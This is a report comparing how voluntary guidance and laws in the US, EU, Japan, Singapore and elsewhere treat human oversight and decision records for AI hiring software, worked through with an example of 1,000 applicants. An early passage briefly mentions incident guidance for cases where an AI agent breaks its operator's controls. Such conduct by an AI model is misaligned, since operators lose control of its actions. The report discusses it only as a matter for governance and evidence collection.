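The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes version 1.0 as under revision, and NIST plans to update the Playbook afterwards. Until then, companies are working with the 2023 text.

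The revision could affect human oversight by accident. GOVERN 3.2 falls under a heading about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The item mentions none of these, so NIST has no obvious reason to delete it, but it will presumably have to rewrite the heading or move the item. A company that cites "GOVERN 3.2" in a policy or contract should add the version number.

NIST has also been adding profiles, which apply the framework to a technology or field. The Generative AI Profile dates from July 2024. In its introduction, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, NIST calls it cross-sectoral because businesses in many sectors use the same kinds of model. On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. KPMG (2026) summarises a preliminary draft on cybersecurity, which is intended for use alongside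 the framework. None of these is about hiring, though an employer whose software uses a language model could draw on the Generative AI Profile.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "superintelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI", and the newest documents use the new terms. Despite the change, the guidance is not limited to systems more intelligent than people. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page the agency has since renamed, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old title.

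NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends collecting and retaining evidence when an agent breaks its operator's controls. The recommendation is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to deployers. Responsibilities after such an incident are still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The report lists evidence collection and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

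### What a match in a crosswalk means

Official crosswalks are meant to help multinational employers satisfy several governments with one set of documents. In October 2023, IMDA and NIST published one between NIST's framework and AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems. In 2024, Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST published two for Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the first on terminology and the second on content. All three predate version 1.2 of Japan's guidelines and Singapore's framework for agents, so they cannot cover what those texts added on approval checkpoints.

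The Playbook also shows Singapore's influence. NIST lists the companion guide to Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework as a resource, and one of the Playbook's questions for companies mentions the "PDPA", Singapore's data protection statute. The question about human involvement in "AI-augmented" decisions also uses PDPC's vocabulary. NIST adopted that question but left out PDPC's three degrees of involvement as possible answers.

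Items on the same subject can still recommend different conduct. On oversight, MAP 3.5 is a natural counterpart to Japan's U-7 i. On records, MEASURE 2.8 can be set beside Japan's C-6, since both concern transparency. Four imaginary employers show how far each pair agrees:

| What the employer does | Japan's text | NIST's text |
|---|---|---|
| Lets software reject everyone below 60, after testing and documenting this process | Departs from U-7 i | Fits MAP 3.5 |
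| Has a recruiter judge all 1,000 applications carefully, but writes no process down | Follows U-7 i on human judgement | Falls short of MAP 3.5 |
| Logs every input, score and rationale, but never examines who could answer for a rejection | Follows C-6 on logging | Falls short of MEASURE 2.8 |
| Analyses its accountability risks in detail, but keeps no logs | Departs from C-6 | Fits the wording of MEASURE 2.8 |

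An employer can show that it complies with MAP 3.5 without showing that a person judges its applicants, while another employer may have excellent human judgement but no records to prove it.

PDPC's method is closer to NIST's on oversight, because it also ends with a documented choice that the company makes for itself, but one part of PDPC's method corresponds to several NIST items. MAP 5.1 covers the probability and severity of harm, GOVERN 3.2 covers the roles, and MAP 3.5 covers the oversight process. The two still differ on records, since PDPC suggests an audit trail of the AI-augmented decision, while MEASURE 2.8 is about examining a risk.

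A compliance officer can therefore use a crosswalk as an index to find where to start reading, but still has to compare the two texts and look for what is missing.

### The OECD's due diligence guidance

The OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance for responsible AI starts from a company's responsibility for harm. The OECD's due diligence process has six steps: a company adopts policies, identifies actual and possible harm, prevents or reduces it, tracks the results, communicates what it did and helps to provide a remedy. The OECD developed this process for problems such as forced labour in supply chains, and the guidance applies it to AI.

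Human oversight fits mainly into the third step, as one way to prevent or reduce harm. The employer could have a recruiter read borderline applications, but it might also correct the software or stop using it. Documentation supports the later steps, because the employer needs records of past applications to track results and provide a remedy.

This approach leaves a company less room to simply accept a risk that falls on others, because due diligence covers harm to people as well as losses to the business. It also extends to business relationships, so the employer should raise a fault with its supplier even if its recruiters have learned to work around it. Like NIST's framework, the guidance is not binding, and a general duty to prevent harm doesn't specify how many of the 950 applications a recruiter should read.

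### The thousand applications under NIST's framework

NIST does not specify which of the 1,000 decisions need a person. The employer decides this through its own risk tolerance and oversight policy, and could leave the 950 rejections to the software. The people it assigns should be proficient in their roles, know the system's limits and be able to override or disengage it. The employer should test whether their oversight works, but NIST sets no minimum time per application. The employer should also document roles, oversight processes, risks, tests and incidents. The Playbook suggests audit logs, but none of the five subcategories specifically calls for a record of the recruiter's reasons. The employer sets the retention period. Applicant 612 should have a way to appeal if the employer adopts MEASURE 3.3 or MANAGE 4.1, but neither gives applicants a right to see their scores.

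## Where similar requirements are law

None of the guidance from Japan, Singapore, Australia or NIST specifies how many months to keep logs or gives applicant 612 a right to see them. The European Union has laws on both points. California's privacy rules define what a person must do for a decision to count as human, and a Texas statute protects some companies that follow a framework such as NIST's.

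### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules on human oversight and logs cover "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices (Annex I), and AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit assessment (Annex III). Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* lists filtering job applications among the Annex III uses, so the employer's scoring software is high-risk. Adding a recruiter probably wouldn't change that. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final one.

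Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the log three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after selling it, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 does not list what an entry must contain for hiring software. Logging each score, time and model version would easily serve these purposes. But a supplier might argue that logging only faults and updates does too, and the log would then lack applicant 612's score.

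Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. An investigator can therefore find out who confirmed a match, but not why. Article 12 does not require an equivalent entry when a recruiter confirms a rejection, so even this binding law does not call for a decision record in hiring.

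### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 deals with human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, either by building in the necessary measures or by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults;
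- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

A person can have all of these abilities without ever using them. If a trained manager is over the loop, monitoring the scoring software and able to reverse any rejection, the employer can probably comply with Article 14 without anyone reading the 950 applications. Japan's voluntary U-7 i is stricter on this point because it calls for human judgement whenever a business evaluates a person.

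The EU's legislators intended human oversight to reduce risks, in particular those that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Oversight is not meant to make up for a badly built system, so if the scoring software cannot read foreign qualifications, the supplier should fix that instead of relying on a recruiter to notice.

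Remote biometric identification again has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because it can catch more errors. If each reviewer misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%, but the figure stays at 20% if the second reviewer simply trusts the first.

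The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### The employer's duties and the six-month minimum

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of the deployer, in this case the employer. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the software according to the supplier's instructions. If the employer has reason to think that the software presents a risk, as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

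IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says evidence of human oversight should include a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. It warns that companies often point to an organisation chart instead, but naming a manager is not enough.

Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Article 19 (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website) places the same duty on providers. This covers cases where the employer subscribes to a service and the supplier holds applicant 612's score, but it doesn't guarantee that the employer can get the score quickly.

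Six months is a minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. If applicant 612 complains after eight months, an employer that deleted its logs after six will have to explain why that was long enough for a hiring decision. Other laws can change the period, and data protection law in particular may require earlier deletion. Even so, the EU's rule gives companies much less freedom than Japan's "prescribed period".

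### The new dates for high-risk systems

None of these duties applies to hiring software yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed them. The amended Article 113, as the European Union published it, gives these dates:

| High-risk systems | Start of the main duties |
|---|---|
| Annex III, including hiring and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
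| Annex I, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs unjustifiably. They changed the timetable but not the oversight and logging rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces all 43 amendments to the Act, none of which changes Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26. The legislators also softened Article 4, on general AI literacy, so companies must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. Employers must still appoint competent overseers under Article 26.

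A transitional rule could delay the effect much longer. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale or into service before that date. An employer could therefore buy scoring software in 2029 that falls outside the high-risk rules because the supplier sold the first copy in November 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since. Suppliers that often retrain their models will find it harder to claim this exemption, although whether retraining alone changes a design significantly is debatable. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

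Under Article 86, people can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the classification rules in Article 6 start in December 2027. An employer would presumably refuse to explain a decision until then, and a court might well agree.

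### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Applicants in the EU already have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, divides it into three conditions: there is a decision about an individual, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or affects the person significantly. Recital 71, in the GDPR's introduction, gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

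When all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. People don't have to object first, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

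In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. A lender had refused a loan to a person the court calls OQ after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ the score but treated the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

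The court disagreed. It ruled that producing the score is itself automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person, as quoted in PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies*. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it made no difference that bank staff might take part, since they followed the score. National Law Review's *CJEU Decides on Use of Automatically Generated Scoring Values* (2023) also concludes that a score counts as an automated decision if it makes someone ineligible in practice.

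The CJEU was concerned that treating only the lender's final step as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The lender would be answerable for a score it could not explain, while the agency that could explain it would have no duty under Article 22. The judgment did not make credit scoring illegal. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permitted such scoring.

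It is less certain how far the reasoning extends to hiring. SCHUFA produces scores on its own account for many lenders. If a software supplier processes applications only on the employer's instructions, the employer would normally remain responsible. But if a recruiter accepts every low score, the employer could hardly argue that the score was merely advice.

The court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". A recruiter who examines all 950 proposed rejections and reverses 19 has followed the software in 98% of cases, which sounds like "almost all". But if the recruiter established from the other 931 applications that those applicants were unsuitable, the score didn't determine the result. The employer would need evidence of that, such as notes the recruiter made before seeing the scores. A company therefore has a reason to keep decision records even though the AI Act does not specifically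 require them.

### California's definition of human involvement

California defines human involvement more precisely. Its rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) are regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies mainly to larger businesses. Mondaq's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* quotes the definition of ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

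A tool substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes this as an exception for companies with enough human involvement. Under the regulations, the person who decides must:

1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
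3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All three conditions have counterparts in the voluntary guidance:

| California's condition | Similar voluntary wording | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Know how to interpret the output | Japan recommends training in the limits of AI; NIST suggests proficiency standards | California asks about the person who makes this decision, not the training programme |
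| Analyse the output and other relevant information | PDPC expects an informed decision; Japan asks approvers to consider the grounds independently | California lets the reviewer see the score first |
| Have authority to change the decision | NAIC asks for authority to intervene and override | NAIC's overseer may be responsible only for the system as a whole |

The California test applies to the decision itself, whereas NIST's MAP 3.5 applies to the oversight process. The California test also addresses a recruiter who can say no but never opens a file. Like the voluntary texts, though, California sets no minimum time for the analysis.

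Unlike Japan's U-7 i, California's rules let an employer reject people automatically. An employer that does so must give notice before using the tool and respect applicants' rights to information and, with exceptions, to opt out. A company can avoid these duties by passing the test, which requires involving a person properly, but it can also avoid them by pretending to do so. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to exaggerate how carefully their reviewers work.

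The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) defined automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) to also include tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision. Under that definition, a recruiter who read an application but relied heavily on a tool's score could still have been using ADMT. The agency narrowed the definition before adopting the rules, but some commenters still thought it too broad. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its responses to public comments, the agency rejected that criticism and said it had tailored the definitions to protect consumers' privacy.

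### Colorado's lost defence

Some American states have gone beyond defining oversight by giving legal protection to companies that follow a voluntary framework. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which was to be the first major example, would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company that found and corrected a violation could have defended itself by showing that it otherwise followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework.

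No company used that defence. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the Act on 27 April 2026. On 14 May, before the Act could take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced it. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. Companies that adopted NIST's framework to qualify for the old defence no longer have that reason to follow it.

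Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, focuses on notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, so a recruiter's involvement does not by itself exempt scoring software, as it can in California. The record retention period is three years, according to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, from the news aggregator Particle.news.

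The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI might delay it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If an employer gave none of the 950 applicants the required notice, and each omission counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $19 million.

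### The safe harbour in Texas

Texas has a safe harbour in force. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) describes the statute, which took effect on 1 January 2026, as more favourable to innovation than other AI laws. For example, the state has to show intent to prove algorithmic bias, so an employer whose software accidentally misreads applicant 612's career has probably not broken this law and doesn't need the safe harbour.

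Two law firms describe the protection differently. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* refers to a safe harbour for "substantial compliance" with recognised frameworks and advises companies to consider aligning their AI programmes with NIST's. This could suggest that following a framework is enough. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes a narrower protection for a company that discovers its own violation. One way to qualify is to find the violation in a risk review while substantially complying with a framework.

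The narrower reading fits the statute better. The clause that DLA Piper quotes begins with a defendant that discovers a violation and ends with "an internal review process", which makes sense only as one way to discover the violation. A company that follows NIST's guidance but first hears of its violation from the attorney general would therefore not qualify on this ground.

The clause names NIST's Generative AI Profile and also accepts "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". Scoring software that doesn't generate text would fit NIST's main framework better. That phrase might also cover the guidance from Japan, Singapore or Australia, since governments issue it and companies use it, but a Texas court would have to decide whether each text counts as a risk management framework.

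A voluntary text can gain legal effect without becoming compulsory. NIST publishes a profile, the Texas legislature refers to it in a statute, and a company documents its oversight, tests and reviews accordingly. If the attorney general sues, those documents help determine whether the company is liable. Because the statute refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change the requirements for protection without a vote by the Texas legislature.

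"Substantially complies" is much harder to define, because NIST lets companies choose how to use its framework. That freedom is sensible in voluntary guidance but awkward in a legal test. An employer that documented, tested and regularly reviewed a fully automatic rejection process would have a reasonable case for substantial compliance. A court might decide that this selective use of the framework falls short, but NIST's text sets no minimum for the court to apply.

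The EU uses voluntary texts in a similar way. A company that follows an official harmonised standard can be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. The standards are voluntary, but their late arrival was one reason the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea combines binding duties with non-binding guidelines. Its AI Basic Act and the Act's decree took effect on 22 January 2026 and have special rules for "high-impact" AI, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists human intervention and supervision, a meaningful explanation of outcomes, and documentation of safety measures among the duties. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* adds that operators must define when and how people can intervene,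 provide ways to interrupt the system and undo its actions, train staff, and name a responsible manager with contact details. By default, they should keep documents on risk management, explanations, user protection and human oversight for five years. That is ten times the EU's minimum for logs, but the records are different, and an operator could keep its oversight plan for five years without keeping an individual applicant's score. Government guidelines add checklists and forms, which Baker Botts describes as non-binding but intended to shape how companies carry out the law. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticised the draft decree for delaying the law's consequences and narrowing its reach so far that regulation became largely symbolic.

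### The 950 rejections under EU and Californian law

EU and California law can produce different results for the same 950 applicants, depending on what the recruiter does. The AI Act column assumes the software is subject to the high-risk rules from December 2027.

| How the employer handles the 950 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects them and nobody looks | Possible if a competent person monitors the system and can override it | Prohibited unless an exception applies | No human involvement, so the ADMT duties apply |
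| Recruiter presses "reject all" | The same | Probably still automated, since the score decides every case | No human involvement, because nobody analysed the applications |
| Recruiter reads a random 50 of them | The same, with better evidence of monitoring | The other 900 rejections remain automated | No human involvement for the other 900 |
| Trained recruiter reads each application and can change the result | Goes beyond what the articles specifically require | Not solely automated if the recruiter doesn't draw strongly on the score | Human involvement |

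In the EU, the GDPR provides the protection for individual applicants that Article 14 of the AI Act lacks. The employer might argue that automatic rejection is necessary for entering into a contract with the person it hires. European data protection authorities have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. The argument is much weaker with 1,000 applications, which one recruiter could read in just over a week. Even if it succeeded, applicant 612 could still ask for a person to reconsider the rejection.

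The 50 shortlisted applicants are in a better position under both laws if the recruiter does more than pick the highest scores, but this doesn't help the employer with the other 950.

Article 15 of the GDPR also gives applicant 612 a right to obtain a copy of the personal data the employer holds about them, which would normally include the score of 41, and meaningful information about the logic of any automated decision that falls under Article 22. None of the voluntary texts provides this right, though it extends only to data the employer still has.

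## How companies turn guidance into procedures

An employer that wants to follow the guidance, or has to obey the laws, still needs its own procedure for who reviews what, when a case goes to someone more senior, and which records to keep. Several large companies have publicly described their procedures. They mostly explain how they approve an AI system before launch, and say much less about how a person reviews the system's individual decisions.

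### Approval before launch

MIC and METI's appendix to the Japanese Guidelines has columns on companies that are promoting AI governance. The ministries picked these companies as examples, so their procedures are probably better than those of an average firm. Four of them work roughly like this:

| Company | Who reviews a project | What leads to closer review | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
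| Fujitsu | Legal, development, diversity and business departments, jointly, in an ethics review that is compulsory for all the group's business deals | Ethical problems in a project, which then receives close support | AI projects, on a central platform |
| NTT DATA | An AI governance office with specialists in technology, law, intellectual property and security | A rating of "prohibited" or "high risk" | Risk checks, in compliance software |
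| SoftBank | An AI governance office, with advice from an ethics committee that includes outsiders | The project's place on a four-level scale from low to prohibited | Check sheets |
| Toshiba | Developers answer a questionnaire and receive a risk rating with advice | Risks that remain, since developers repeat the process to reduce them | Questionnaire answers and "quality cards" written from the user's point of view |

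NTT DATA gives the clearest example of a review that changed a project. A team was planning an image-generation service for the public, using a model whose output had drawn complaints of copyright infringement. The governance office helped the team switch to another model. NTT DATA has also reported that it kept incidents down across about 200 AI projects between April 2023 and the end of 2024. Without a figure for earlier projects, it is hard to tell how much the reviews contributed.

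SoftBank uses the Guidelines as criteria for risk checks, at risk review meetings and in internal audits, according to MIC's *ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第29回）議事概要* (2026), the minutes of a February expert meeting. The company defined its four risk levels partly so that employees could classify projects easily.

Easy classification matters because a project often reaches the specialists only if somebody rates it as risky. A team eager to launch its hiring software may persuade itself that the software only "supports" recruiters and rate it low. The company could have someone outside the team re-rate a sample of the low-risk projects. One of the imaginary companies in the appendix has a similar worry about its audits, because colleagues tend to be lenient with each other. It is too small for an audit department, so it adds developers who did not work on its AI management system to the audit team. To guard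 against leniency, the team reports to an auditor who answers directly to the executive in charge.

Another imaginary company noticed that a checklist becomes a formality if it keeps growing, so it removes items once staff do them out of habit. But the company then has no record of whether staff still do them, and habits can lapse when people leave.

A small company can manage with a much simpler setup. At ABEJA, a Japanese AI start-up with about 100 employees, one member of staff combines this work with legal duties and reviews the ethics of every project when checking its contracts. Difficult cases go to a panel of outside experts. Every project needs a contract, so whether it gets a first ethics review doesn't depend on its team's own risk rating.

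The city of Kobe chooses how to review an AI system based on its possible effect on people. If a system could seriously affect citizens' rights or interests, the department in charge of information security policy examines it with a 48-item worksheet. For other systems, a section head completes a simpler check. The assessment covers ten subjects, including responsibility for decisions. The threshold for the worksheet review is close to the idea of a consequential decision, and a hiring tool would clearly meet it.

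### Approving a system and reviewing a decision

All these procedures are for reviewing a project or a system. Suppose the employer with 1,000 applications had a governance office like NTT DATA's. The office rates the scoring software as high-risk in April, asks for a bias test and approves the launch in May. That approval applies whether the software goes on to reject 950 applicants or a million. In October the software rejects applicant 612. The office's file shows that specialists examined the software, but it contains nothing about that application.

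Approving a system before it is used is still worthwhile because it can stop a bad system before it harms anyone, which reviewing individual cases cannot do. But Japan's U-7 i calls for human judgement when a business evaluates a person, and an employer cannot meet that by having approved the system earlier.

Guidance for ordinary users of AI deals more directly with individual cases. In March 2026, the Japan Users Association of Information Systems, whose members are companies that use IT, published a guideline on generative AI with 16 examples from business. The guideline treats AI output as a draft, holds the person who uses it responsible for it, and calls for a "final check by a human". In personnel work, it says people should check and correct the output because it may be biased or wrong. In finance, important messages and final bookings should require a person's approval. For public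 services, the association recommends logging the answers and the documents they are based on.

A "final check" is easy to remember, but it leaves out most of what PDPC or California expects of a reviewer. The association does not say what the recruiter should compare the output with, how long the check should take or how anyone could tell afterwards that it happened. Its own document contains an error that a final check presumably missed. The entry on call centres gives the setting as an inclusive meeting for people with disabilities and speakers of several languages, apparently copied from a different example.

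Members of MIC's expert group expect the same weakness in the approval of AI agents. In MIC's *ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第28回）議事概要* (2025), the minutes of a December 2025 meeting, Hayashi warned that approval could become an empty formality when the agent supplies the proposal, the reasons and the shortlist of options. A ministry official replied that important decisions, such as those affecting someone's property or life, should include human judgement, but that requiring it too often would defeat the purpose of using AI.

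The group was discussing draft slides that proposed mandatory human approval for high-risk operations by agents. MIC and METI did not keep that wording in their March summary. Kozuka pointed out that mandatory approval would mean different things for a provider and a business user, and wanted the Guidelines to ask providers for contracts that make human approval possible. An employer that buys its software may be unable to add an approval step that the supplier left out.

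### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Some companies have had outsiders check their procedures. Amazon Web Services obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001 for AI services in November 2024, and NTT DATA followed in November 2025, according to the appendix. The standard, which dates from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to direct its AI work. It resembles ISO/IEC 27001, the better-known standard for information security.

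A company first defines which activities the management system covers. It then assesses the risks and the possible effects on people, and selects controls. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company has to explain in a "statement of applicability" which it uses and which it leaves out. Those most relevant to oversight and records are:

- **Event logs.** The company decides at which stages of a system's life to log events. Logging must at least cover the time when the system is in use.
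- **Responsible use.** The company defines and documents its processes for using AI responsibly, sets objectives for this and makes sure that people use each system as intended.
- **Roles.** The company assigns responsibilities for AI according to its needs.

The standard covers human oversight in the accompanying guidance on responsible use, not as a separate control. Among other things, this guidance suggests having human reviewers with authority to override the system. A company can adapt the guidance to its circumstances, so the standard leaves it about as much freedom as NIST does.

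The auditor usually works in two stages, first checking the documents and whether the company is ready, then checking whether people do what the documents describe. For the scoring software, an auditor might read the rule on logging, ask for the log of a particular day and interview a recruiter. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies.

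Auditors work with samples. If 5% of an employer's decision records lack a reason and the auditor looks at 20 of them, there is about a 64% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who finds none may reasonably conclude that the problem is not widespread, but cannot rule it out. It is also much easier to check that a record gives a reason than to check that the reason was the real one.

A certificate therefore shows that the company has a working system for managing AI within a stated scope. It does not show that a hiring model is accurate or fair, or that anyone reads the applications. An employer could choose to reject applicants fully automatically, assess the risks, log the scores, review the process every year and still qualify. A supplier's certificate proves even less about the employer. If the scoring software runs on a certified cloud service, the audit covered how the cloud company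 manages its own AI services, not the recruiter's work.

MIC and METI also caution that outside auditors bring expertise and experience from other firms but don't necessarily know a company's particular problems, and that a company relying on them may become passive. The ministries advise settling the audit's criteria and scope in advance. An applicant or business customer who is shown a certificate should first ask about the audit's scope.

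### What companies report in surveys

Surveys cover more companies than the columns do but give less detail about each. The Japanese ministries' latest survey on the Guidelines ran online from 15 October to 7 November 2025, among member companies of five associations, including those for deep learning, information services and AI governance. According to MIC and METI's slides, 81% of respondents knew of the Guidelines, but only 46% reported using them. Companies interested in AI are more likely to join such associations and to answer the survey, so the figures for Japanese business as a whole are probably lower.

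The share of companies using the Guidelines throughout the organisation rose from 19% to 35% in a year, while awareness hardly changed, from 79% to 81%. Some of the increase in use may come from a change in the sample. The previous survey, described in MIC's *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024), covered only three associations and aimed for about 50 responses. The 2025 survey added two more associations, including the AI Governance Association, whose members are unusually likely to use such guidelines.

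The larger difficulty is the meaning of "use". When Ochiai, a member of the expert group, asked about it, an official said the survey had not defined the word and had largely left it to respondents, according to MIC. Ochiai thought the true figure might be higher, because a bank may follow a financial-sector standard that includes parts of the Guidelines without realising where they came from. The figure could just as well be lower if respondents counted forwarding the file to colleagues once as use.

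A separate question about purposes is more informative. MIC and METI list the most frequent answers:

| What companies did with the Guidelines | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrote or updated internal rules | 41 |
| Shared them internally as a reference | 30 |
| Surveyed AI risks and picked out the important ones | 23 |
| Passed the content on to other companies or departments | 12 |
| Used them in training | 11 |
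| Consulted them for contracts or quality agreements with others | 10 |

These purposes don't include reviewing individual decisions or keeping records of them. Companies may do both under the rules they wrote, but the survey can't show whether they do. The most common purpose received 41 answers, so a few companies answering differently could change the order of the less common ones.

Respondents and experts gave practical reasons for not doing more. The Guidelines are long, the relevant passage is hard to find, and words like "appropriate" are too vague to act on. Some companies lack people who can analyse risks in detail. Others see little reward for following a text that nobody enforces. The ministries have since drafted a guide for beginners, which may help with the first two problems but not with the lack of reward. Human review depends heavily on transparency and on staff and skills,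 and members of the AI Governance Association, which runs a self-assessment tool, tend to score low on both, according to MIC's minutes.

Australia has better evidence of a gap between what companies believe and what they do. The Responsible AI Index for 2024, commissioned by NAIC, surveyed 413 executives responsible for AI development and asked about 38 practices. While 78% believed their organisation was using AI safely and responsibly, the index found this to be correct in only 29% of cases. The average organisation had adopted 12 of the 38 practices. The executives reported these practices themselves, so inspecting the companies' files might have produced an even lower figure.

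Asking companies about their practices works better than asking about their principles, and asking for numbers would work better still. A survey could ask how many AI-assisted decisions the company made last month, how many of them were reviewed by a person, and how many were changed by the reviewer. A company that cannot answer probably has no decision records.

### A decision record for applicant 612

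None of the frameworks supplies a template for such a record, but their separate recommendations contain most of what it needs. Suppose the employer has changed its procedure, so that a recruiter now reads every application before any rejection goes out. The job is to run the payroll of a mid-sized company. A full record for applicant 612 could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it allows someone to check |
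|---|---|---|
| Case | Applicant 612, payroll manager, selection criteria version 2 | Which criteria applied |
| Material | Application of 3 October, two pages, stored unchanged | Whether the reviewer had the complete file |
| System | Scoring model 4.1, settings of 1 October | Whether a fault found later affected this case |
| AI output | Score 41: qualifications 20, experience 15, test 6 | What the software contributed |
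| AI explanation | None; the software only adds up points | Whether a stated reason came from a model |
| Reviewer | K. Mori, recruiter, trained on this software on 2 September | Who decided, and with what preparation |
| First judgement | Reject, 10:04, before opening the score | Whether the reviewer formed an independent view |
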